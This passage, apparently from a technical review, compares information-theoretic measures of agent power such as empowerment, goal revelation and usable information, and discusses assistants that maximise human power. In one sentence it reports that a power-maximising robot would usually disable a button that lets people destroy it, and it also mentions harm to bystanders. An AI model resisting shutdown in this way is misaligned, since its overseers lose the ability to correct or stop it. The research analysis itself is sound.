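The agent with the table and the agent that searches afresh are equally likely to hit a random target. But the agent with the table can choose among $2^{40}$ states, while the searching agent can't count on reaching any particular state. With $\zeta = 1$, the searching agent's many negligible chances add up to the same 40 bits, which is a good reason to use a larger exponent. The agent with the table would then score higher, but the searching agent could match that score without extra computation or storage by trying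 the same $2^{40}$ strings every time.

The choice of goals matters just as much. If a goal is a pattern in the first 36 bits of the final state, the same searching agent attains nearly every goal it tries, and its individual power is 36 bits for either exponent. At $\zeta = 2$, changing only the goals raises the agent's individual power by 84 bits.

### From attainment to capacity

Since individual power can be higher or lower than capacity, knowing one doesn't give a limit on the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues convert individual power into a different quantity, $B(s)$, that never exceeds capacity. They start with a list of $N$ goals and assume that the person is equally likely to have any of them. No trajectory may satisfy two goals, and no goal may already hold at the start. Under these assumptions, they prove that

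$$\underbrace{B(s)}_{\text{floor}} \le \underbrace{I(G;\xi \mid s)}_{\text{goal revelation}} \le \underbrace{I(A \to \xi \mid s)}_{\text{directed information}} \le \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}(s)}_{\text{empowerment}}.$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $A$ their actions and $\xi$ the resulting trajectory. Empowerment is the version that allows feedback and counts whole trajectories. Both this paper and Heitzig and Potham's are preprints. According to this paper's disclosure, Anthropic's Claude drafted the text and did the derivations while one of the human authors directed the work. The proofs of the three inequalities are short enough for a reader to check, at about a page.

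**From attainment to revelation.** Imagine an observer who watches the trajectory and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. If the person attains their goal with an average probability of $c$, the observer guesses right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be about a thing they usually guess correctly. Subtracting this limit from the original $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty gives the floor:

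$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1), \qquad c = \frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N}.$$

The function $h(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The expression for $c$ is exact when $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Otherwise it underestimates the average probability, so the floor is still a valid lower bound. If $c$ is below $1/N$, the floor is zero. Above $1/N$, the floor rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

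The person's goal can affect the trajectory only through their actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions put into it. It contains less only when the goal doesn't explain some of the variation, as when someone tosses a coin to choose between two routes to the same shop. People react to what they see, so their actions can share information with events they don't affect, as with the agent that copied coin tosses. The proof therefore uses directed information to measure what the actions put into the trajectory.

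A person's empowerment is the maximum directed information they could generate by behaving in any of the ways available to them. Their actual behavior is one of those ways, so it can't generate more directed information than their empowerment.

None of these steps requires the person to be rational. A person who plans badly has less individual power and a lower floor, but the inequalities still hold. Capacity is an upper bound on the floor, not on individual power. In the windy two-cell world with $\zeta = 1$, the floor and the capacity are both 0.19 bits, while individual power is 0.58 bits.

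The floor can also be far lower than individual power. On the permutation machine, an agent with 40 bits of individual power attains a random target with probability $2^{-88}$, so the floor is only about $10^{-25}$ bits. An observer who gets information only when a goal is attained would almost never get any.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero. In one of their examples, a person stands in a hub that leads to four rooms and has three steps to enter the one they want. There is also a board with seven switches unrelated to the four goals. A robot can either enable the switches and block the way to the rooms, or open the way and freeze the switches.

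With the switches enabled, at each step the person can flip one of them or wait, which gives $8^3 = 512$ trajectories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| What the robot enables | Capacity | Goal revelation | Chance of entering the chosen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
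| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximises the person's capacity would therefore block the rooms. The person would spend three steps trying to enter one and fail in the same way whichever room they wanted. Counting final states instead of trajectories doesn't fix this, because the person can leave the board in 64 patterns (6 bits) but can end up in only five places if the rooms are open (2.32 bits). Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large.

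Nothing in this example is hard to compute, since the person knows exactly what every switch does but has no use for any of them. So capacity can exceed useful power for at least two reasons: the person can't find the right action, or none of the available actions serve their goals. But the result depends on the list of goals. If the person wanted particular patterns on the board, the switches would also score higher on individual power.

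### The permutation as a relabelling

The interface that swapped a person's two goals kept its 0.9 bits of goal revelation, but attainment fell to zero and the floor fell from 0.53 bits to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no function of goal revelation alone can guarantee any attainment, because an interface that always fails can have the same goal revelation as one that usually works.

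The permutation machine does the same thing on a much larger scale. Suppose an agent that wants the state $t$ types $t$. This always works on the copying machine, but on the permutation machine the world ends up in $f(t)$, the state the copying machine would have produced for an agent that wanted $f(t)$. The function $f$ has therefore relabelled the outcomes.

Different targets still lead to different final states, so the final state determines the target. Goal revelation is therefore 128 bits, as are directed information and capacity. But the agent attains its goal only if $f(t) = t$. A random permutation leaves one string unchanged on average, so the expected chance of success is $2^{-128}$, even lower than for an agent that searches.

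An agent can easily work around two swapped goals, but with the permutation machine it would have to invert $f$. Goal revelation is the same however long the agent would need to undo the relabelling, even if that is too long to be practical.

According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed in 2022 that randomly reassigning a keyboard's keys doesn't change the mutual information between a user's commands and the next state. Reddy's group added a term to their objective that favours interfaces where users give consistent commands, assuming that commands become noisier when an interface is unintuitive. Measuring goal attainment avoids this assumption but requires knowing what counts as success.

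### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how the three measures compare when the environment isn't designed to separate them. In each state a person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The outcomes are the goals, and the person always picks the best action for their goal.

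The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Mean individual power was 1.228 bits, about twice the mean capacity. Noise accounted for most of what the trajectories failed to reveal. But in a third of the states, two or more goals also had the same best action, so nobody could have used the person's behaviour to tell those goals apart.

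Which of an environment's 50 states ranked first often depended on the measure. The same state ranked first for capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than the comparison suggests. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

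Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these environments favour agreement, because every outcome is somebody's goal and no interface swaps the outcomes. The simulation doesn't test computational limits, since its people know every probability and can compare all eight actions. If they could examine only two of the eight, their attainment would usually fall, but the capacity of every state would stay the same.

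### What changes for an assistant

An assistant that maximises attainment has a reason to give people information. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a small example in which a robot can do task A or task B and a person wants one of them. The robot can connect two buttons to the tasks and label them, connect them without telling the person which is which, or do task A without asking. Without labels, the person picks a button at random and gets the right task half the time.

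| What the robot does | Capacity | Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Connects and labels the buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Connects the buttons without labels | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Does task A without asking | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Here the person is fully rational once the buttons have labels. Labels make no difference to a robot that maximises capacity, and it would offer unlabelled buttons rather than do task A. A robot that maximises individual power would label the buttons, or do one of the tasks if it couldn't.

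Telling someone a door code has the same effect. Suppose the person may want the door either open or shut. Without the code, they can keep it shut but almost never open it, so they have practically zero bits of individual power. The code raises this to one bit. The capacity at the door with the printed number is one bit whether or not they know the code.

Adding options can have the opposite effect. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu of $k$ options that each attain a different goal, and a person who makes random mistakes according to the model with $\beta$. More options always increase capacity, but they also give the person more ways to choose wrongly. Individual power is highest when $k$ is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has 19 options:

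| Options | Capacity | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 17% | 1.51 bits |

With the best menu, people pick the wrong item almost half of the time, which doesn't seem very considerate. A larger $\zeta$ would make the best menu shorter. With $\zeta = 1$ there would be no best length, because individual power would keep rising towards 4.33 bits as the menu grew. The result also assumes that every additional option is equally likely to attract a mistake, which is probably wrong for a well-organised menu.

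The same approach gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, but further requests lower it because of the delay. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising capacity wouldn't consider human mistakes and so would have no reason to ask.

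Assistants that maximise effective empowerment face the relabelling problem too. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains such an assistant, which doesn't need to guess what the person wants. But if the assistant rewired the controls and the person kept using them as before, the mutual information would be the same.

There is little experimental evidence so far for assistants that maximise attainment. In a small gridworld, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* trained a robot five times to increase a simulated person's power. Each time, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way. Opening the door also lets the person reach more cells, so an assistant that maximised capacity would have had the same incentive. The experiment therefore can't show which measure is better.

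For assistants that people already use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a second floor that doesn't need a model of the person and allows goals to overlap. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose there are eight goals, people attain the one they want 90% of the time, and an average session satisfies 1.6 of the eight, or 20%. Goal revelation is then at least

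$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.65 \text{ bits}.$$

An operator can estimate both percentages from logs if the logs record what each user wanted. The success rate comes from real users, so it already includes their computational limits. However, the calculation assumes that all goals are equally common, and users may stop trying things they have learned they can't do. The operator also has to check that users succeed more often than they would by chance, because the formula would still give 0.32 bits if they never got what they wanted and the other numbers stayed the same.

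Helping one person can harm another under either approach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how assistants that maximise one user's empowerment come to choose actions that raise it at a bystander's expense. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the paper found a measurable loss for the bystander in 27–56% of its randomly generated environments. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by giving much more weight to people with little power when they combine everybody's individual power. However, their robot would usually disable a button that let people destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help.

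The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on the list of goals, which somebody has to write. If the list contains 100 colours for a wall and two treatments for an illness, the colours count for far more than the treatments. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state in the robot's model a goal, where a state includes the history leading up to it. For the person in the hub, each of the 512 ways of flipping the switches would then be a goal, and the robot would block the rooms again.

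## Information costs and usable information

Heitzig and Potham's measure takes a person's limits from a separate model of how they pursue each goal. Other researchers have tried to build the limits into information theory, either by adding a cost for making a choice or by making the amount of information in an outcome depend on who observes it.

### A price for departing from a default

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) argue that an agent should weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of making it. They give the example of an antelope, which would get eaten if it compared every escape route before running. They start from a default $p_0(x)$, the probability that the agent would pick option $x$ without deliberating. Deliberating changes this distribution to $p(x)$.

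Ortega and Braun make three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of options. The cost depends only on the total default probability of the remaining options, it rises as that probability falls, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm fits all three, so the cost is proportional to $-\log q$, where $q$ is that probability. Picking one of eight equally likely doors costs three bits, the same as halving the set three times. They motivate this with an example from physics, in which squeezing a gas molecule into one half of a box takes a fixed amount of work and determines one bit.

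If the agent's choice is still partly random, its average cost is the relative entropy between $p$ and $p_0$. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) also derives relative entropy as the only possible cost if a decision costs the same in one step as in several. The agent then chooses $p$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}D(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \text{with} \quad D(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

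Here $U(x)$ is the utility of option $x$, $\mathbb{E}_p[U]$ is the average utility under $p$, and $D$ is the relative entropy. A larger $\beta$ makes deliberation cheaper. (Dividing $D$ by $\ln 2$ gives the cost in bits.) To find the solution, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting it into the quantity that the agent maximises gives

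$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}D(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best choice distribution, and the decision is worth $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$ to the agent. As $\beta$ increases from near zero, this value rises from the average utility under the default toward the maximum utility. It could therefore replace the maximum in a measure like POWER.

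With a uniform default, $p^*$ is the formula that Heitzig and Potham use to model a person who makes random mistakes. If the requested song on the 100-button jukebox has a utility of 1 and the others 0, an agent with $\beta = 7$ picks the right button 92% of the time, which requires 5.7 bits of information. Picking it every time would require 6.64 bits.

### Information-to-go

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani extend this kind of cost to a whole course of action, starting with the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to reach a goal. Replacing each junction in a maze with a roundabout, where the only decision is whether to take the next exit, turns a route into a string of bits.

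In worlds with noise they use a more general quantity, information-to-go, which compares the agent's future states and actions with a default for each. It satisfies

$$\mathfrak{I}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat p(s')} + \log_2\frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\hat\pi(a')} + \mathfrak{I}^{\pi}(s',a')\right].$$

The first term measures how much the world's response differs from the default for states, $\hat p$. The second is the information cost of the agent's next decision under its policy $\pi$, and the third covers everything afterwards. The default for actions, $\hat\pi$, is the agent's behaviour averaged over the states. If the states occur with the probabilities given by $\hat p$, the average information cost of a decision is therefore the mutual information between the state and the action.

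The agent minimises $\mathfrak{I}^{\pi} - \beta Q^{\pi}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is its expected future reward. The solution is again exponential, and Tishby and Polani compute it by combining the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with the standard method for planning one step at a time. They tested this in a small maze where the agent loses one point for every step. With a small $\beta$, the agent moves almost at random until it reaches the goal. As $\beta$ increases, its route gets shorter and its decisions use more information.

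This approach describes limited bandwidth well. An agent that can take in only a few bits about its situation before each action cannot use a policy that needs more, however easy that policy is to compute. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) models human movement with a cap on the mutual information between what a person senses and what they do. Researchers have also applied similar caps to empowerment.

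The approach also gives a sensible account of habits. In Tishby and Polani's version, an agent that does the same thing in every state needs no information to make its decisions, since its behaviour in each state matches its average behaviour across states. Choosing an action that differs from the usual one takes more information, so an agent with little bandwidth tends to fall back on its routine.

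### The cost of a 128-bit string

Neither version measures how long the agent needs to work out what to do. In the earlier example of a machine that applies a one-way permutation $f$ to a 128-bit string, typing any particular string requires 128 bits of information relative to a uniform default, whether the agent memorised the string or found it by trying an astronomical number of others.

| What the agent does | Runs of $f$ beforehand | Cost against a uniform default |
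|---|---|---|
| Types a random string | 0 | 0 bits |
| Types one memorised string | 0 | 128 bits |
| Copies the target on the copying machine | 0 | 128 bits |
| Tries $2^{40}$ random strings, then types the right one or a random untried one | $2^{40}$ | about $10^{-25}$ bits |
| Searches until it finds the right string | about $2^{127}$ on average | 128 bits |

The agent that tries $2^{40}$ strings does about a trillion runs, but its information cost is close to zero because its search nearly always fails, so what it types is almost uniformly random.

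With a uniform default, Ortega and Braun's formula gives the same value, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$, for the permutation machine and the copying machine, so putting it into POWER wouldn't distinguish them. Heitzig and Potham's model couldn't distinguish them either. With a budget of 40 bits, the formula gives the agent a 32% chance of reaching the target on either machine, but an agent limited to $2^{40}$ runs of $f$ reaches it with probability $2^{-88}$ on the permutation machine.

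The problem comes from assuming that the cost depends only on default probabilities. The memorised string and the string that takes $2^{127}$ runs to find are equally improbable under a uniform default, so they have the same cost. The costs of individual bits don't match the work of finding them either. To learn only the first bit of the right string, the agent can run $f$ on the strings that begin with 0 until it finds the target or has tried them all. On average, this takes three quarters as many runs as finding the whole string, but the first bit accounts for only 1/128 of the cost.

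Changing the default can distinguish the two machines. Suppose the default is to type the requested state 99% of the time and a random string otherwise. Reaching the target every time then takes about 0.01 bits on the copying machine and 135 bits on the permutation machine. But an agent with a fast method of inverting $f$ would also need 135 bits, although it finds the string easily. The analyst could reduce this to zero by making the method's output the agent's default. Tishby and Polani allow the default to contain anything already known about the process, up to a complete model. But to choose such a default, the analyst must first know what the agent can work out easily, which the formula doesn't provide.

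### Counting random draws

Ortega and Braun's theory is meant to cover more than bandwidth. Their earlier *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes a trade-off between the utility of an action and "the resource cost of finding the action". They answer the objection that relative entropy leaves out the search by interpreting $\beta$ as the amount of searching an agent does.

In this interpretation, the agent draws options at random, remembers the best one so far and stops when its resources run out. It doesn't solve the trade-off itself, which would be harder than finding the best option. An observer of many such searches sees a distribution of choices that shifts towards better options as the number of draws increases. Ortega and Braun give an example in which the agent draws numbered balls from an urn. The numbers go up to ten, and the agent's score is its best number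 minus 0.02 for each draw. The agent does best by stopping after about 35 draws, because by then another draw is expected to improve its best number by less than 0.02.

This does count computation, and its answer for the permutation machine is reasonable. Each draw raises the probability of success by at most $2^{-128}$, so searching isn't worthwhile unless a run of $f$ uses almost no resources. The connection with relative entropy is weaker. Ortega and Braun prove that, for any finite set of options, the exponential formula with $\beta = m$ approximates the best of $m$ random draws when $m is large enough. On the permutation machine, $m$ must be around $2^{128}$. For $m = 2^{40}$, the formula makes success practically certain, but the $\beta$ that matches the agent's actual success rate is about 28, the natural logarithm of $2^{40}$.

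Ortega and Braun, with Dyer, Kim and Tishby (2015), later defended the theory more fully and listed its planners based on random sampling as one of its advantages. But the number of draws measures effort well only for an agent that searches at random. In the nine-cell grid, an agent that works outwards from its starting cell finds a 30-step plan in at most 45 lookups, while one that draws action sequences at random may need many more attempts. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their costs and an algorithm's time and memory to future work.

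### Information for a limited observer

Cryptographers, unlike planners, want to prevent an observer with limited computing power from working something out. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message usually contains a lot of information about the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. This makes Shannon's measure a poor guide to whether a cipher is safe in practice.

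Andrew Yao proposed a different kind of entropy in 1982, based on how far efficient programs can compress data. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) uses a related definition, in which data has at least $k$ bits of computational entropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from data with $k$ bits of ordinary entropy. By this measure, a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator can have close to a million bits of computational entropy, even if the seed had only 128 bits. Håstad and colleagues proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. According to *Computational Entropy* (2019), cryptographers have also built encryption schemes and digital signatures from one-way functions.

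Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a counterpart of mutual information. They specify a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes a piece of data $x$, or no data (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability distribution over the thing to be predicted. (In these formulas, $f$ is a prediction rule and not the permutation.) The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family achieves:

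$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right].$$

Predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, measures how much seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the data, so $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when a piece of data makes the prediction worse.

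Computation can increase $\mathcal{V}$-information. An observer that can read English but cannot decrypt anything gets practically no usable information about a letter's subject from the encrypted text, but gets a lot once the letter is decrypted. By the data processing inequality, processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else. This theorem still holds, although Xu and colleagues describe the increase in $\mathcal{V}$-information as a violation of it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

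### Reading the goal off the outcome

An agent that simply types its target $t$ on the permutation machine has a goal revelation of 128 bits, but an observer has to invert $f$ to recover the goal from the outcome.

Now take an observer that can run $f$ on $q = 2^{40}$ strings and knows nothing else about it. There are $N = 2^{128}$ equally likely goals. With probability $q/N$ the observer finds the goal, and otherwise it can only rule out the $q$ strings it tried. Its usable information about the goal is therefore

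$$128 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{N}\right)\log_2(N - q) \approx 4 \times 10^{-25} \text{ bits}.$$

On the copying machine, the same observer sees the goal directly and gets all 128 bits. So the two machines differ in $\mathcal{V}$-information, even though they have the same capacity and the same relative entropy with a uniform default.

Usable information depends on the direction of prediction. Anyone who knows the typed string can predict the final state by running $f$ once, so the usable information from the string to the state is 128 bits. A planner has to work from the state back to the string, which is hard.

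The observer learns almost nothing here because $f$ is a random permutation. A one-way function may hide much less. It could, for example, leave the first half of its input unchanged and scramble the second half with a one-way permutation, so that anyone could read half of the input even though nobody could efficiently recover all of it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that for any one-way permutation $f$ and any constant $c$, an efficient observer of $f(X)$ still lacks more than $c\log n$ bits about the $n$-bit string $X$ once $n$ is large enough. The proof turns the observer's predictions into an attempt to invert $f$. If every such attempt succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits must be missing. For $\varepsilon = 2^{-88}$, that is 88 bits, while the direct calculation for the random permutation shows that practically all 128 are missing.

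### Programs that store the answer

$\mathcal{V}$-information still depends on the best rule in a family, so a program that already contains the answer can again inflate it. One of Xu and colleagues' examples uses RSA encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but decrypting it requires a private one. For any fixed public key, there is a fast program that has the private key built in and decrypts every message. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained all fast programs, the encrypted messages would have high $\mathcal{V}$-information. In the example they have almost none because $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of language-processing functions, which presumably doesn't include that program.

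*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, charges for the length of the program as well. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among all those that run within the limit. Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $P(X)$ is the probability it gives to the data. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a limited observer can learn from it. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

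Suppose a manufacturer has made a thousand doors with printed numbers and an observer wants to predict their codes. Without a time limit, a short program can predict every code by factoring the numbers. With a realistic limit, the observer can either store the codes in its program or leave them unpredicted. Both options add about 20 bits per code, or around 20,000 bits in total, so storing the codes has no advantage. Storage does help when one short secret makes a lot of data predictable, such as a private key that decrypts thousands of messages.

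Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. One experiment used data from "rule 30", a fixed rule for updating a row of cells that are each on or off. People believe the rule is hard to run backwards, but no one has proved that it is one-way. A network learned to predict the row eight steps later as well as Shannon's theory allows, but predictions of the earlier row from the later one stayed worse than that limit.

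In another experiment, $h$ cells of the starting row were hidden from the network. The computation it needed to learn the task grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if it was trying all $2^h$ possibilities.

Predicting the moves of a chess game from its final position was harder for the networks than predicting the position from the moves, but with enough computation they also learned more structure from the harder task. This suggests that practice can help an agent when a problem is hard but has structure, whereas on the permutation machine there is nothing to learn except individual entries. The estimates depend on the type of network and how it was trained, so they don't rule out a better method.

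### Limits on both the chooser and the observer

None of these papers defines a capacity that limits both the agent who chooses and the observer who interprets the outcome. Xu and colleagues limit the observer but take the relation between $X$ and $Y$ as given, so their definition doesn't require anyone to choose $X$. Ortega and Braun, like Tishby and Polani, penalize the information used in choosing but place no computational limit on anyone who interprets the outcome.

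A simple way to combine the two ideas is to let $M$ be a message, $\mathcal{A}$ a set of programs that turn messages into action sequences, and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of observers who try to recover the message from the final state:

$$C_{\mathcal{A},\mathcal{V}}(s) = \max_{p(m),\;\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} I_{\mathcal{V}}(S_n \to M).$$

With no limits on $\mathcal{A}$ or $\mathcal{V}$, this is ordinary capacity. The formula is an illustration and comes from none of these papers. On the permutation machine, the chooser and an observer who can run $f$ $2^{40}$ times can agree on $2^{40}$ strings in advance. The chooser types one, and the observer runs $f$ on all of them to see which matches. This gives a capacity of at least 40 bits, the same as the individual power of an agent with a table of $2^{40}$ solved targets.

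For a single door with a printed number, though, the new capacity is one bit, because $\mathcal{A}$ contains the program that types the correct code. A workable definition would therefore have to fix the chooser's program before picking the door at random, or use the program that a particular agent runs. Penalising program length, as Finzi and colleagues do for observers, would discourage stored answers, but it would also penalise the door's owner for knowing her own code. The definition would also need to specify each side's time and memory, what they can agree on beforehand and whether they use the channel once or many times.

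If the program belongs to a particular agent and the message is its goal, the formula without the maximum measures goal revelation for a limited observer. On the permutation machine, an agent that types $t$ then scores practically zero, and an agent that can invert $f$ scores 128 bits. This is a clear improvement, but an agent that swaps two goals still scores 0.9 bits, because even a very limited observer can undo the swap.

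The choice of observer can also matter more than what the agent can do. Suppose an agent sends a friend one of 1,000 possible messages, encrypted with a key that only they have. The friend always gets the intended message. An outsider who can't break the cipher gets practically no usable information from the encrypted message, while an observer with the key gets about 10 bits. Similarly, if the observer of the permutation machine can invert $f$ quickly and the agent can't, the agent that types $t$ scores 128 bits even though it almost never gets the state it wants.

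## Counting only some action sequences or states

Leaving most action sequences or states out of the calculation can also bring capacity closer to what an agent can do. Researchers have done this mainly because exact empowerment takes too long to compute, but some also wanted to describe an agent with a small memory. A number that suits one of these aims can be wrong for the other.

### A few remembered sequences

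In 2009, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment*, argued that no animal could plausibly examine every long action sequence. They divided an agent's memory into two parts. In its working memory, the agent can examine every short sequence, usually of up to five steps. Its long-term memory has a limit in bits, so an agent with 2 bits can keep four sequences. The method starts from a complete model of the world and goes through these steps:

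1. Calculate the empowerment of the starting state over $n$ steps, using every sequence.
2. Sort the sequences into as many groups as the long-term memory can hold, so that knowing the group reveals as much as possible about the final state.
3. Keep one sequence from each group.
4. Extend each kept sequence by every possible $n$-step continuation and return to step 2.

The output is a short list of long sequences. Anthony and his co-authors used the list to suggest behaviour and no longer tried to score states.

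One test of the method used a grid where the agent can move in four directions but can't stay put. The agent has 64 three-step sequences, which lead to only 16 different cells. When it could keep 16 sequences, it kept one for each cell and lost no empowerment. When it could keep only 12, it dropped the sequences to the four cells that the most sequences lead to. On an open grid, these are the cells next to the start, and nine sequences end in each of them, while only one ends three cells due north. In another test, the agent kept four of 4,096 six-step sequences, typically ones leading to cells that no other sequence reached.

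For sequences of 15 steps, the agent kept 16 sequences after every five steps. It examined $4^5 + 2 \times 16 \times 4^5 = 33{,}792$ sequences instead of all of the roughly one billion possible, and the final list still contained sequences leading far out in all four directions.

An open grid with a fifth action, "stay", and a horizon of 30 steps again gives about $9 \times 10^{20}$ sequences. If the agent keeps only four five-step sequences, which go straight north, south, east and west, and can chain six of them in any order, with repeats allowed, $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences remain. The published method is stricter because it cuts the list back to four after every extension. It examines 65,625 sequences in total.

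| What the calculation includes | Sequences | Final cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | about $9 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,861 | 10.86 bits |
| Four five-step sequences in any order | 4,096 | 49 | 5.61 bits |
| Four 30-step sequences | 4 | 4 | 2 bits |

An agent that can count its steps can walk to any of the 1,861 cells without a stored route, so both smaller figures are far too low for it.

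The method can also overestimate what an agent can reach. Suppose the analyst treats the door's secret six-digit code as known, and the agent has room for two sequences. The method tries all million codes, then keeps the correct one and a wrong one because they have different outcomes. The result is one bit, the same as the full capacity. The method limits what the agent can store after the search, but not the search itself. The preference for unique sequences makes this worse, since a limited agent is unlikely to find a state that only one sequence in a million reaches.

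Searching in stages can produce the opposite error. Suppose the method examines three digits at a time and keeps 16 of the 1,000 possible three-digit sequences. Each sequence leaves the keypad in a different state, so the method has no basis for selecting the one that begins the correct code. It will probably drop that sequence, and the result will wrongly indicate that the agent can't open the door.

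### Strategies in Sokoban and Pac-Man

Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, criticises the method for favouring extreme states and sometimes keeping sequences that hardly differ in strategy. His thesis includes a 2014 paper, with the same co-authors, that extends the method to look beyond the end of each sequence, which they call soft-horizon empowerment.

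The agent first considers every opening $a$ of $n$ steps. It then looks $m$ steps further ahead and gives all the continuations $b$ equal weight:

$$p(s_{n+m} \mid a) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} p(s_{n+m} \mid a, b).$$

Here $B$ is the set of $m$-step continuations. Openings with similar possible futures go into the same group, and the paper interprets each group as a strategy. From each group, the agent keeps the opening it expects to leave it with the most empowerment.

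One test used a simplified version of Sokoban with no target squares and a box blocking a doorway. The agent kept two of its 256 four-step opening action sequences. When it looked three steps further ahead, it nearly always chose to push the box aside or into the doorway. When it looked five steps further, it most often chose to stand beside the box without moving it. From there it could still push the box to either side of the door and could reach 38 states instead of 31.

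A harder level had three boxes, each in a small room where a wrong push would trap it for good. The agent had 268 million possible 14-step sequences, which led to 229 states. Only 13 of the sequences brought a box out as far as possible. The program kept four sequences in each of 100 runs. Those four included one that brought the first box out that far in 81% of runs, the second in 43% and the third in 69%, and they covered all three boxes in 35%. Nobody had told the program to move the boxes, so this is decent evidence that the method can pick out useful actions without a goal.

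The program avoided examining all 268 million sequences by extending the horizon one step at a time for the opening steps and keeping one sequence for each state it reached, much like the outward search of the nine-cell grid. In a deterministic world, this gives the same empowerment as examining every sequence. But the computation still grows with the number of states, so the method is impractical for the panel of 100 switches or a large Sokoban level.

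In the Pac-Man test, three ghosts chased the player through a maze, and the program received no reward for surviving. When the program looked no further than its opening, planning a longer one didn't help it survive, because a final state where the player was dead counted as much as any other. With one extra step of foresight it began to avoid the ghosts, and more foresight led to longer games. However, the computation needed for soft-horizon empowerment still grows exponentially with $m$.

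### Tree search and narrow passages

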